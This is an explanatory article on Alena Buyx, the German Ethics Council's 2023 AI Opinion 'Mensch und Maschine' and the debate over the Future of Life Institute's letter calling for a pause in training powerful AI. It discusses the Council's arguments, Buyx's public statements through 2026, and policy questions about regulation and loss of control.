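# Alena Buyx, the German Ethics Council and the 2023 debate over pausing AI

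## What are the German Ethics Council and the 2023 pause letter?

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) is an independent body of experts that advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions, mostly from medicine and the life sciences. On 20 March 2023 it published a long report on artificial intelligence, *Mensch und Maschine* (Humans and Machines). The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, issued an open letter dated 22 March that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Council had no part in the letter, but both texts reached the German public within about ten days. The Council's chair, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, took part in the debate that followed.

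So many people were listening because of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. A user types a question or an instruction, and ChatGPT writes a reply. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI introduced a stronger model, GPT-4. It could hold human-like conversations, compose songs and summarise long documents, according to *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, a Reuters news report from the end of that month. Developers train such a model before release by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it until its output is good. Training the largest models takes enormous computing power, which only a few companies can afford.

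### A council that advises and does not decide

A short federal law, the Ethics Council Act, has governed the Council since 1 August 2007. The Council's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024), includes the full text. Under the Act, the Council has 26 members. The President of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, appoints them, half on the proposal of the Bundestag and half on the proposal of the federal government. They serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Members of federal or state parliaments or governments cannot serve on the Council. The membership is meant to cover a range of disciplines and ethical outlooks, and in 2023 it included lawyers, theologians, philosophers, physicians and natural scientists, one of whom was also a cystic fibrosis campaigner. Two seats were empty that year, so the Council had 24 members when it dealt with AI.

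Its main product is the Opinion (Stellungnahme), a formal report with recommendations for politicians and lawmakers. The Council can write one on its own initiative or when the Bundestag or the government commissions one. It also holds public events and reports to parliament every year on the state of public debate. It has few if any other powers, and cannot ban a product, license a company or oblige a minister to reply. Its budget for 2023 was two million euros.

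The Act makes the life sciences a particular focus of the Council's work but does not limit it to them, so the Council can also consider artificial intelligence. In late 2020, Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked it to take up the relationship between humans and machines.

The way the Council reaches a position matters when interpreting its chair's statements. A working group drafts a text, which the full Council then discusses and votes on. Members who disagree can have their dissent printed with their names. For urgent matters, the Council can issue an "ad hoc recommendation" more quickly, but this needs a majority of all members, not only of those present. With 24 members, that meant 13 votes. The Council used this route during the pandemic but not for the pause letter; its only publications in 2023 were an Opinion on AI and one issue of its newsletter.

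### Alena Buyx

Buyx is a physician with further degrees in philosophy and sociology. At the Technical University of Munich, she is Professor of Ethics in Medicine and Health Technologies and directs the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine. She previously held posts at the universities of Kiel and Münster, Harvard, University College London, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in London, where she was deputy director. Much of her research concerns new medical technology. She favours an approach she and her colleagues call "embedded ethics", in which ethicists work with the developers of a medical innovation from the beginning instead of judging the finished product. She therefore came to the AI debate from medicine, where she was used to considering how a particular tool affects patients and doctors.

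Buyx joined the Council in 2016 and became its chair in May 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. Ethics councils usually get little public attention, but in 2020 and 2021 Germans were arguing about who should get a vaccine first and what the young owed the old, and the Council was publishing recommendations on such questions. Buyx explained them on television and in the newspapers. From December 2021 she also sat on the expert panel that advised the federal government on the pandemic. By the time ChatGPT appeared, many Germans already recognized her and were used to hearing her discuss difficult public questions. Her second term ended in April 2024, and she had to leave because the Act allows only two.

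Buyx's interviews do not bind the Council. Under its rules of procedure, members take no instructions and speak for their own convictions, and only the full Council can adopt an Opinion. Buyx was speaking for a text the Council had adopted when she presented *Mensch und Maschine* to the press with the philosophers Judith Simon and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who had led the working group. On questions outside that text, she was giving the view of one informed member. But the same rules also have the chair represent the Council publicly, and a viewer who sees "Chair of the German Ethics Council" under a speaker's name cannot easily tell which role the speaker is in.

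### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, campaigns against large-scale risks from new technologies, above all AI. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation is a major donor. Elon Musk's signature drew most of the headlines, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its own staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it.

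The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues that AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that a change of this size requires careful planning. It says this planning is not happening because laboratories are racing to build systems that even their makers cannot understand, predict or reliably control. The letter asks whether to let machines fill the information channels with propaganda, whether to automate all jobs, and whether to build minds that might one day replace humans. It argues that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions, and that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the letter says that point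 has come.

The letter therefore calls on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all the key players, since a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter thus contains two different proposals, a voluntary pause by companies and a state ban as the fallback, and a person could easily support the first but reject the second.

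The institute also set out what the time was for. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance, so that any system built to them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Alongside this, developers were to work with policymakers on:

- new regulatory authorities for AI,
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power,
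- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic,
- auditing and certification,
- liability for harm that AI causes,
- public money for safety research,
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

Most of this list is regulation. The letter asked for both regulation and a pause, so the 2023 debate was not simply a choice between the two.

The demand was also narrower than many headlines suggested. The institute did not ask for a general halt to AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed online, so a German school worried about chatbot-written homework would have noticed no difference.

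The letter was also vaguer than it looked. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work it cites, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Future of Life Institute answered this kind of objection by saying that the computing power used in a training run is a good proxy for the power of the resulting system, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. That is workable, but the letter sets no threshold, and without one nobody could have verified the pause. The institute also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, but it hoped the pause would build political will for the rest. It pointed to human cloning as a precedent, and to the 1970s, when biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California.

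Mitchell's broader complaint, which other critics shared, was that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI systems already do, for instance through racist or sexist bias. Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

### Two dates and a growing list of names

Accounts differ on when the letter came out. It is dated 22 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute has always counted from that day, but news coverage began a week later. Billy Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023) reported it in TIME early on 29 March, and *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) covered it on the philosophy news site Daily Nous the same day. An embargo probably explains the gap. The institute wrote that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media before the institute was ready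 to publish it widely. So the letter dates from 22 March, but the public debate about it began on 29 March.

The leak also allowed pranksters or malicious users to add people who had never signed to the list of signatories. The name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared briefly, and Perrigo noted that TIME could not confirm that all the signatures were genuine. The institute later tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, including Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Some signatories ran AI companies. Fortune (2023) mentioned Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy of the laboratory Conjecture.

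Counts of the letter's signatures range from about a thousand to over thirty thousand, mainly because writers checked at different times. Axel Spies, in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*, an April 2023 commentary for the American-German Institute, gave more than 1,400, which was probably out of date when it appeared. The table below takes its early May figure from *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), a post on a signatory's blog, Science Surf, and its September figure from the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

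| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Daily Nous |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 5 May 2023 | 30,000 | Science Surf |
| 21 September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

Almost everyone who signed the letter did so in the first six weeks. Fewer than about two thousand people signed over the next three years, which suggests that the letter drew interest mainly in spring 2023.

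No coalition of laboratories paused. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead", although Axios also thought the letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. The Future of Life Institute agreed that the pause had never happened and found that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

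### The extinction statement and the order of events

A second public appeal, often confused with the pause letter, followed on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not call for a pause or any other measure, so agreeing with it is not evidence that a person wanted laboratories to stop. The lack of demands helps to explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, whereas Perrigo had found no OpenAI employee among the pause letter's signatories when it became public. Some people, including Bengio, signed both.

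The Council published its Opinion on 20 March, before both appeals, so it could not have been responding to either. Its members had been working on the Opinion for about two years when ChatGPT came out. The Act also requires the Council to send every Opinion to the Bundestag and the government before publication, so the text must have been final some time before 20 March. GPT-4, the pause letter's benchmark, was released only six days before that date. The Council later described the two appeals in its annual report, in a review of the year's public debate, but took no side on them there.

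- Late 2020: the Council begins work on humans and machines.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI introduces GPT-4.
- 20 March 2023: the Council publishes its Opinion, *Mensch und Maschine*.
- 22 March 2023: date on the pause letter.
- 29 March 2023: newspapers and websites report the pause letter widely.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.

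## What did the Ethics Council say about AI in March 2023?

The Council concluded that AI should extend what people can do and must not reduce it, and that people always remain responsible for the results. It applied these principles to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. It did not recommend that anyone stop developing AI, and it said very little about the fear behind the pause letter, that developers might lose control of their systems.

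### How the Opinion came about

According to the full text of *Mensch und Maschine* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), the Bundestag had already set up two commissions of inquiry, one on AI and one on vocational training for a digital working world. In October 2020, Schäuble asked the Council to complement their work with a more basic Opinion that drew on several disciplines. The Council had touched on the subject before, in Opinions on big data in health care and on robots in nursing. It questioned AI researchers at a public hearing in February 2021 and later held a closed hearing on schools.

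The working group's leaders were Simon, who holds a chair in the ethics of information technology at the University of Hamburg, and Nida-Rümelin, who was then a deputy chair of the Council. Simon has since become a deputy chair too, as Sommer (2025) notes in *Denken bleibt Pflicht*, an interview with her about universities and AI.

The Council's opinion is more than 400 pages long, including the summary and bibliography. Of its 49 recommendations, 39 each concern one of the four fields and ten apply to all four.

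### Why machines do not act, according to the Council

The Council begins its argument with the word "intelligence". Psychologists cannot observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from how people perform on tests, and the tests cannot show whether it is one ability or several. The Council therefore advises reading the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" as a metaphor.

The Council then distinguished three kinds of AI. Narrow AI does one sort of task, such as reading X-rays. Broad AI works across many, and the Council thought language models were moving in that direction. Narrow and broad AI differ in degree, but strong AI would differ in kind because it would have mental states, insight and emotions. By this definition, a robot that imitated every human ability perfectly might still not be strong AI.

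The Council argued that reason requires more than intelligence. Theoretical reason aims at true judgements, and software looks rather similar to people in this respect because it processes information, draws logical conclusions and follows rules. But the Council held that the systems then available did not understand meaning, had no intentions and could not refer to a reality outside language. Practical reason aims at acting responsibly over a whole life and requires eight abilities, including empathy, weighing conflicting goods, giving reasons for one's moral judgements and resisting impulses. In people, these abilities work together in a living body that has grown up among other people. The Council doubted that even a complex machine could ever have them in this form.

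The Council uses "action" in a narrow sense, for what a person does purposefully, intentionally and under control. A sneeze that knocks over a glass is therefore not an action. In this sense, if machines have no intentions, they do not act, however much they change in the world. That conclusion depends on machines having no intentions, which the short version of the Council's Opinion assumes at this point.

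The Council supports that assumption partly with a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers look fluent to people outside, but the person doesn't understand them. The Council adds that the people who do know Chinese are those who wrote the rule book. This last point fits modern language models badly, because their rules form during training and are not written by hand. The Council itself points out that even experts who can see the code cannot fully follow those rules.

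The Council also defined action narrowly for the practical reason that a looser definition would count all sorts of devices as agents. That is a sensible reason for choosing a definition, but it is not evidence about what machines can do.

The Council turns last to responsibility, which it breaks down into five questions: who is responsible, for what, towards whom, before whom, and under which norm? If a bank lets software decide on loans, the applicant is the person affected, a court may be the authority, and a rule against discrimination may be the norm. Only a person can be responsible, whether the developer, the manager who bought the software or the employee who uses it, and the Council admits that dividing responsibility among them is often difficult. It gives the example of a programmer whose mistake later causes a self-driving car to injure someone. If the programmer could have foreseen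 and avoided the mistake, the programmer was negligent, and the car's autonomy is no excuse. Nida-Rümelin told the press that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them.

In her statements for the press conference that launched the Opinion, Buyx (2023) asked whether there could be strong AI, an independent machine intelligence equal to the human kind, and whether future machines could act intentionally in the full sense. Her short answer to both was "no". The Council was less united on this point than her answer suggests. According to a footnote in the Opinion, members disagreed on whether machines lack genuine understanding in principle, or whether this holds only for present systems and those of the foreseeable future. On responsibility, too, the Council ruled out treating machines as persons now or in the foreseeable future, but did not rule it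 out forever.

### The test for every use of AI

The Council did not object to people handing tasks to machines as such. Its test is whether doing so expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's capacity to act for reasons and to be responsible for their actions and lives. Simon explained in the Council's newsletter, *Infobrief 01/23* (2023), that we develop technologies for certain purposes, but they also affect us in turn.

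Applying the test means asking how much of a human activity the machine takes over, from one small step to all of it, and whose options change. A system can widen one person's options while narrowing another's. For example, a welfare office that automates its decisions may free its staff for other work but leave applicants with nobody to talk to. The Council was most concerned about the people subject to such decisions, because they usually have no say in whether an office buys the software.

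The effects can also arise without anyone intending them. People tend to trust automated recommendations more than they should, which is known as automation bias. An official who formally has the last word may still approve whatever the software recommends, so the software in practice makes decisions it was only meant to support.

Buyx summed up the result for journalists as "AI must not replace human beings". Taken literally, that goes further than the Opinion. The Council rules out complete replacement where a task depends on people meeting each other, but accepts partial replacement in many cases. At the same press conference, Nida-Rümelin said that software could take over from teachers in areas such as vocabulary and arithmetic.

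### From the surgery to the welfare office

AI does best on the test in medicine. Software that recognises tumours in images can help doctors find cancer earlier, which gives patients more treatment options and leaves doctors more time to talk to them. The risk is that doctors lose skills they no longer practise or stop checking the machine's suggestions. The Council wanted all relevant patients to have access to AI applications that careful studies have shown to be better than conventional treatment. But it recommended against replacing doctors entirely, even where staff are short, because patients in complex treatment need a person who takes responsibility for it. It saw psychotherapy as one of the few areas where AI was already replacing professionals entirely, through apps that offer a kind of therapy without a therapist. Such an app may reach someone who would otherwise get help too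 late or not at all, so the test has no simple result here.

The Council recommended that AI systems in schools be evaluated more strictly the more of the teaching they take over. A program that drills one topic and demonstrably improves pupils' skills is fairly unproblematic, but a tutoring system that replaces the teacher needs much closer scrutiny. This recommendation rests on the idea that education forms a person's judgement, and that pupils need other people for this.

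The Council's members disagreed about whether cameras and microphones should ever be used to monitor pupils in class. Some developers want software to read pupils' attention and emotions from video or sound, so that teachers can adapt their lessons. All members were sceptical of such monitoring, and the Council called this kind of analysis unacceptable with the technology then available. Some members would allow it in future if it demonstrably improved learning and did not unacceptably harm privacy and autonomy. Others thought the harm unacceptable in any case and wanted the monitoring banned in schools. At least part of the Council was therefore willing to ban a use of AI outright, though that is a much smaller step than banning the training of a model.

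In public communication, platforms already use algorithms to select most content. This helps users find things faster, but the algorithms determine what is relevant before users can consider the alternatives, and they are designed to keep users on the platform and show them advertising. The Council recommended that platforms also offer their content without personalised selection, and let users choose to see views opposed to their own. It also suggested considering a publicly accountable European alternative to the commercial networks. It conceded that researchers did not yet know how strongly platforms affect political opinion.

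In public administration, an official who departs from the software's recommendation normally has to explain why. To counter automation bias, the Council proposed examining whether officials should instead have to justify following the recommendation, which would make agreeing with the software at least as much work as disagreeing with it.

Simon told the press that even if software predicts with 99 per cent probability that a person will commit a crime, we can never know whether the person in front of us is among the one per cent who will not. If the figure is accurate, an official who treats a hundred such people as future offenders wrongs one of them.

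Simon's point holds for punishment or detention, even if a human official cannot identify that one person either and probably makes more mistakes. The Council notes that German law gives each person certain unconditional protections, which better overall results cannot outweigh. Simon's point is weaker where officials have to rely on some estimate anyway, for instance when they judge the risk posed by someone on probation. The Council welcomed software that corrects people's intuitions in such decisions, provided that a person still examines the individual case.

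### Ten themes across all fields

The last part of the Opinion collects problems that came up in all four fields:

1. **Scope for action:** plan each use for its own field and check the actual consequences soon afterwards.
2. **Predictions:** use AI to support decisions, with identifiable people who can and must take responsibility for them.
3. **Individuals and statistics:** keep judging individual cases, because a pattern in a group may not hold for a particular person.
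4. **Skills:** watch for abilities that people lose when machines take over, and train against the loss.
5. **Privacy:** limit online tracking and the trade in personal data, which can also make people afraid to behave freely.
6. **Data for the common good:** make useful secondary uses of data easier, for example in medical research.
7. **Infrastructure:** avoid depending on a few systems or suppliers, and make it easy to switch.
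8. **Long-term effects and misuse:** consider both when development planning begins, since early choices are hard to reverse.
9. **Discrimination:** set up well-equipped oversight bodies, with higher demands where people cannot avoid a system.
10. **Transparency:** set binding standards for what operators must explain, to whom and when.

Much of this resembles other ethical guidelines for AI, and the Council cites a count of 84 of them by 2019. Under the data theme, the Council complained that strict readings of data protection rules sometimes hold up patient care and research, which is a less usual complaint for an ethics body. On discrimination, it made a point close to one in the pause letter. Software cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose, and the Council did not want to leave that choice to developers.

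### ChatGPT, loss of control and a moratorium

The Opinion discusses ChatGPT in several places, although the theologian Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, a member of the Council, said at a Council event on schools in December 2023 that ChatGPT had not yet been in view when the Opinion was written. In the introduction, the Council cites the debate about ChatGPT as a reason for thinking about humans and machines at all. It later warns that ChatGPT's answers can be indistinguishable from good human work, even on tasks such as academic term papers. The Council also uses ChatGPT as an example when it discusses broad AI in the chapter on concepts. A footnote shows that someone consulted OpenAI's page on ChatGPT on 10 February 2023, less than six weeks before publication.

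In substance, though, Gräb-Schmidt had a point. None of the 49 recommendations names ChatGPT. The eleven on schools deal with tutoring systems, robots that let absent pupils take part, and classroom monitoring. A teacher wondering what to do about chatbot-written homework would find only general principles. The Council had apparently worked out its framework before November 2022 and then added ChatGPT as an illustration. ChatGPT was more prominent in the Council's publicity. Nida-Rümelin told the press that it forces us to ask what education is for, and a later Council flyer on the Opinion opens with the chatbot.

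The Council hardly discusses loss of control in the pause letter's sense. It says that people use terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" in debates about the far future, and that these terms will play no part in its analysis. A footnote defines the "singularity" as a possible point after which AI surpasses human intelligence in every respect and keeps developing itself without control. The Council discusses at length how much control doctors, officials and citizens have over the systems they use or live with. It also calls some public fears about AI misguided but does not say which.

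No recommendation proposes a moratorium on training, but given the order of events this is no sign that the Council opposed one.

### Do intentions matter for control?

Even if the Council is right that no machine has intentions, the fear expressed in the letter remains, because a system can get out of control without them. The Opinion itself contains examples. German financial law limits automated trading partly to keep computers from setting off a crash. Two companies' pricing programs can also interact, without anyone directing them, until the companies no longer set their prices independently.

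Under the Council's definition of strong AI, a machine could simulate human thought perfectly and still have no mental states. But a perfect simulation of planning would produce the same plans as real planning, and any harm from those plans would be the same. The Council's "no" to strong AI is therefore compatible with very capable and very dangerous AI.

The best reply on the Council's behalf is that it denied machines intentions in order to settle who answers for them. If a machine can never be to blame, a company cannot use its machine's autonomy as an excuse, and is itself at fault if it releases a system it cannot control. The Council wanted people to keep effective means of control and to remain visibly in charge at the end of every technical procedure. That is impossible with a system that nobody understands or can predict. The Council's premises might therefore support a moratorium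 on such systems, although it did not draw that conclusion.

The Ethics Council could add that people may well lose control gradually, by trusting recommendations, forgetting skills and building institutions that no longer work without the software. Its Opinion covers this in far more detail than the pause letter does.

This reply addresses part of the fear, but not the possibility that a powerful model fails suddenly and irreversibly, perhaps during training, before any doctor or official has used it. Knowing whom to blame would not undo the damage, and for that situation the Council offered only its general advice to consider long-term effects and misuse from the start.

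### Reception and later work

In the newspapers, Sascha Lobo, a columnist on digital matters, criticised the Opinion, while Björn Hayer defended it. The Council called AI a "permanent topic" in its report on 2023. In June 2026 it returned to digital matters with an Opinion on children and young people.

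## What did Alena Buyx say about ChatGPT, a pause and regulation?

Buyx repeatedly called for rules on AI from 2020 on, but her known statements do not show whether she wanted laboratories to pause. She presented the Opinion two days before the date on the pause letter. Neither her August 2023 editorial nor the published accounts of her television appearances and lectures give her view of the letter. That is not evidence that she opposed a pause or avoided the question. As chair of the Council she was often in the media, and somebody may well have asked her about the letter.

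### Ethicists in the development team

Her approach to AI is older than ChatGPT. In July 2020, Buyx and seven colleagues proposed "embedded ethics" in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She explained the idea a month later in *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development* (2020), an interview from the press office of the Technical University of Munich (TUM). She said that everybody agreed medical AI needed more ethics, but that engineers had few concrete solutions. Under her approach, ethicists join the development team on the first day, attend its regular meetings, and raise and analyse ethical and social problems while the design can still change.

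Her example was a project in the Alpine town of Garmisch-Partenkirchen, where TUM researchers were developing robots to help old people live independently. They planned model flats where seniors would live with the robots. An open layout with few doors would let the robots move around easily, but it might upset old people, who are used to having private rooms. The engineers had not explicitly considered this until it came up in a joint meeting. If they had noticed only after building the flats, they would have had to add walls.

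A pause stops the work so that people can write rules for it, whereas embedded ethics needs the work to continue, because the ethicist comments on decisions as the team makes them. The ethicist also depends on the team's willingness to listen. The interviewer asked whether companies might use the approach for "ethics washing", to feel safe without changing much, and Buyx replied that nobody could be certain of avoiding that. She added that embedded ethics alone would not make AI ethical, and that doing so would ultimately take laws, codes of conduct and possibly state incentives.

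The approach suits a care robot better than a general-purpose model such as GPT-4. The team in Garmisch knew who would live with the robot and could ask them what they wanted, but a chatbot's makers cannot know whether the next user will want a poem or medical advice. An ethicist at OpenAI could have raised objections but could hardly have kept a competitor from training a stronger model, and that race worried the letter's authors. A laboratory could both employ ethicists and pause, so Buyx's support for embedded ethics does not show what she thought of the letter.

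### ChatGPT at the press conference

Buyx spoke for the Council on 20 March 2023. In her prepared remarks, she mentioned ChatGPT mainly to explain why AI had become topical. She said AI had reached the public debate by November 2022 at the latest, but people had been living with machine-learning algorithms for much longer. Such software could help diagnose cancer, teach English vocabulary or determine who received certain welfare benefits, and it could influence how people behaved on social media. She named one worry in particular, the effect on democracy when platforms' algorithms select what people read and discuss.

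These questions are all about how people use AI. She did not discuss training ever more powerful models, which became the main topic nine days later.

### A wake-up call on television

Buyx responded to the AI developers' own warnings on n-tv's interview show "Frühstart" and ZDF's political TV programme "Berlin direkt". *Discussion about Artificial Intelligence*, from her Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine, summarises both appearances. The summary is undated, but it refers to a recent warning from developers and scientists such as "the CEO of ChatGPT", who must be Sam Altman of OpenAI. Altman's name was on the pause letter only briefly, when pranksters could still add signatures. He did sign the extinction statement, as Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) reported on 31 May.

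Buyx was therefore probably on television in early June 2023, and the warning was probably the one about extinction. Altman had also spoken about the dangers of AI to a US Senate committee in mid-May, so this is not certain. Either way, these appearances were probably not her answer to the pause letter.

According to the institute, Buyx saw the warnings as a "wake-up call" about major challenges that already existed. She said AI was developing rapidly and "to a certain extent, on its own", and had to be controlled. But she reminded viewers that a legal framework was already in place and that work on new rules was under way.

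The point about existing law was fair. That spring, OpenAI had switched off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in response to an order from the Italian data protection authority. But data protection law deals with personal data and does not limit how capable a model may be. The point was therefore a better answer to people who thought no law applied to chatbots than to people who feared the next generation of models.

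Buyx wanted above all for everyone involved to agree on red lines. Her first example, which comes from the Council's Opinion, was that AI should not replace humans. She also wanted foresight about changes in the labour market, and protection against dangerous applications and increasingly convincing misinformation. She said politicians and the public had to demand this from the big companies.

Most of these are goals more than red lines. A regulator can check whether a company has broken a rule against training a model of a certain size before it has passed a safety test. It is much harder to tell when a company has failed to show foresight about jobs. A red line on training would have amounted to a moratorium with conditions, so how far Buyx's position differed from a pause depends on what she would have prohibited. The institute's summary is short and mostly in indirect speech, and she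 may have been more specific on air.

### "Immature technology" and an uncanny feeling

Altman visited TUM at the end of May 2023 and called ChatGPT the most useful tool humanity had ever created. In a press release of 21 June, *ChatGPT in robotics* (2023), the university asked its researchers whether that was true for robots as well, and they were cautious. Klaus Diepold, a professor of data processing, found ChatGPT's texts eloquent but not intelligent. His students had used it to generate a homework assignment that read well, but none of its references were correct. He argued that a robot handing a glass of water to a nursing home resident cannot be allowed even one mistake of that kind.

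Buyx was one of about 20 professors on TUM's generative AI task force. She said that "a still immature technology has been unleashed on the world, in a sense," and that there was therefore now a rush to recommend legal rules.

This is probably the closest she came in 2023 to the pause letter's complaint that companies were moving faster than anybody could prepare for. But she was talking about products already in use, which the letter would have left online. Someone who shared the complaint might conclude that companies should wait for the rules or that lawmakers should hurry up, and Buyx spoke only about the rules.

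She also argued that societies obviously have the right to shape the use and regulation of AI. The data for training the models ultimately "come from all of us", she said, and companies have used them for technologies that will soon permeate the world we live in. The point about data seems to me the weaker half of her argument, because it supports a claim to payment, or to a say over the data, at least as well as it supports safety rules. Everyone will have to live with the technology, and that is reason enough to regulate it, just as pedestrians may ask for speed limits without having helped to build the cars.

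In the same release, Buyx also insisted on looking for benefits. Some American hospitals were using bots, under supervision, to hold long discharge interviews with patients and answer all their questions. Researchers were using generative AI to analyse protein folding, hoping to find new molecules for cancer drugs.

Two months later, she wrote the editorial for the German Ethics Council's newsletter. She wrote that she had long known AI would become important, but had not expected ChatGPT and similar tools to enter everyday life with such force. She called what they could already do "fascinating and somewhat uncanny at the same time", and said it is wise to pause and think thoroughly when a technology causes such mixed feelings.

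The pause Buyx praised in that last sentence was a period of reflection by the Council, an advisory body, while the companies carried on as before. She went on to write that "we" had done exactly this for more than two years, meaning the Council's work on its Opinion. Out of context, the sentence looks like support for the pause letter. She signed the editorial as chair, but the surprise and unease in it were her own.

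### Nuclear power, bioweapons and bans

In 2024, after her time on the Council had ended, Buyx gave a public lecture in Heilbronn on whether medical AI was a "horror or savior". According to TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Artificial intelligence*, a press release about the lecture, she called herself an optimist and found the public discussion hysterical. She disagreed both with people who expected AI to solve climate change and the shortage of skilled workers and with those who saw it as the biggest threat to humanity. She called AI "a true dual-use technology, like nuclear power", meaning that it can do both great good and great damage.

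Her examples came from medicine. She said that calculating the molecules for a new drug used to take years and now takes six hours, but that the same algorithm could also develop 40,000 toxic "bioweapons" in the same time. The figure appears to come from a 2022 experiment in which researchers had a drug-design program search for poisons instead of medicines. The program proposed 40,000 molecules, including some known nerve agents. "Bioweapons" is the wrong word because these were chemicals, and they were only designs on a computer, still some way from weapons. The experiment does support her main point, because the researchers only had to reverse the program's search goal.

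She also described software that detected tuberculosis in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for humans. It turned out that the software relied only on the edges of the images, which showed whether a stationary or a mobile device had taken them. Presumably patients who needed the mobile device were more often ill. Such software would fail in a hospital that used its machines differently, and a doctor who saw only the success rate would have no warning. Buyx concluded that AI must not be a complete black box.

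She again referred to the Council on whether AI could develop consciousness, surpass human intelligence or act in a morally responsible way. According to the release, the Council's unanimous answer was no. That is too simple, because its members disagreed, as noted in the footnote, and the Council left "superintelligence" out of its analysis. The three questions also need separate answers, since a machine might surpass people at most tasks without being conscious.

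Buyx recommended transparency, mandatory labelling of AI and common global minimum standards, and called bans "absolute nonsense". There are good reasons not to read this as her verdict on the pause letter. The words are the press office's paraphrase and may be blunter than what she said. They come right after her call for labelling, more than a year after the letter, and the surrounding text doesn't discuss training models. She probably didn't mean every ban, either. Red lines are of little use without bans on crossing them, and the same press release welcomes the EU's ban on using facial recognition to monitor pupils' attention.

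The comparison with nuclear power also points to stricter rules than labelling, because operators must address safety and get a licence before they build a reactor. Germany went further and closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. A German audience could therefore accept her comparison and still conclude that some dual-use technologies are not worth having.

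Buyx concluded that Europe had to keep up technologically, because only then would there be a balance of power in which Europeans could demand certain standards from others. This is a serious argument against Europe stopping alone, but a weaker one against a pause that includes all the leading laboratories, which is what the letter proposed.

She set a firmer limit in October 2024, when Gebhart (2024) interviewed her for *Medical ethicist Alena Buyx* at a trade fair for social services in Nuremberg. She said AI should take over whatever is tiring, annoying and repetitive, especially administrative work, but stay out of "the core area of nursing work", by which she meant the relationship between patients and the people who care for them. The discharge bots she had mentioned a year earlier are hard to judge by this rule, because they save time, but a long conversation with a patient who is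 about to go home is also part of caring for that patient.

### The warning of September 2026

In March 2026, Buyx talked to the Süddeutsche Zeitung about whether AI should make life-and-death decisions, according to *Alena Buyx Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026). The notice comes from MCML, a Munich research centre for machine learning to which she belongs.

By September, Buyx was talking about AI as a whole. An agency report headlined *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), or "Buyx warns of uncontrollable AI risks", described her as worried about the global AI race. She pointed out that scientists had been giving such warnings for many years. Slowing AI development was being debated again that month. *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), published on 14 September, collected expert responses to Anthropic's chief executive, who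 had called for better control and slower development of powerful models. Other heads of AI companies had agreed with him. Buyx was not among the nine researchers who contributed.

Her emphasis had changed. In Heilbronn she had tried to calm a discussion she found hysterical, and now she was herself warning about the race and the loss of control, both concerns raised in the pause letter. Models had become far more capable in the meantime, which may be part of the reason.

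But the change is smaller than the headline suggests. She had already said on television in 2023 that AI was developing partly on its own and had to be controlled, and a technology "like nuclear power" was never harmless. Her worry about the race is also not yet a demand for a particular policy. It could lead to a pause or an international treaty, but it could just as easily lead to a Europe strong enough to insist on minimum standards, which she had recommended in Heilbronn.

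## Who in Germany wanted a pause, and who wanted regulation instead?

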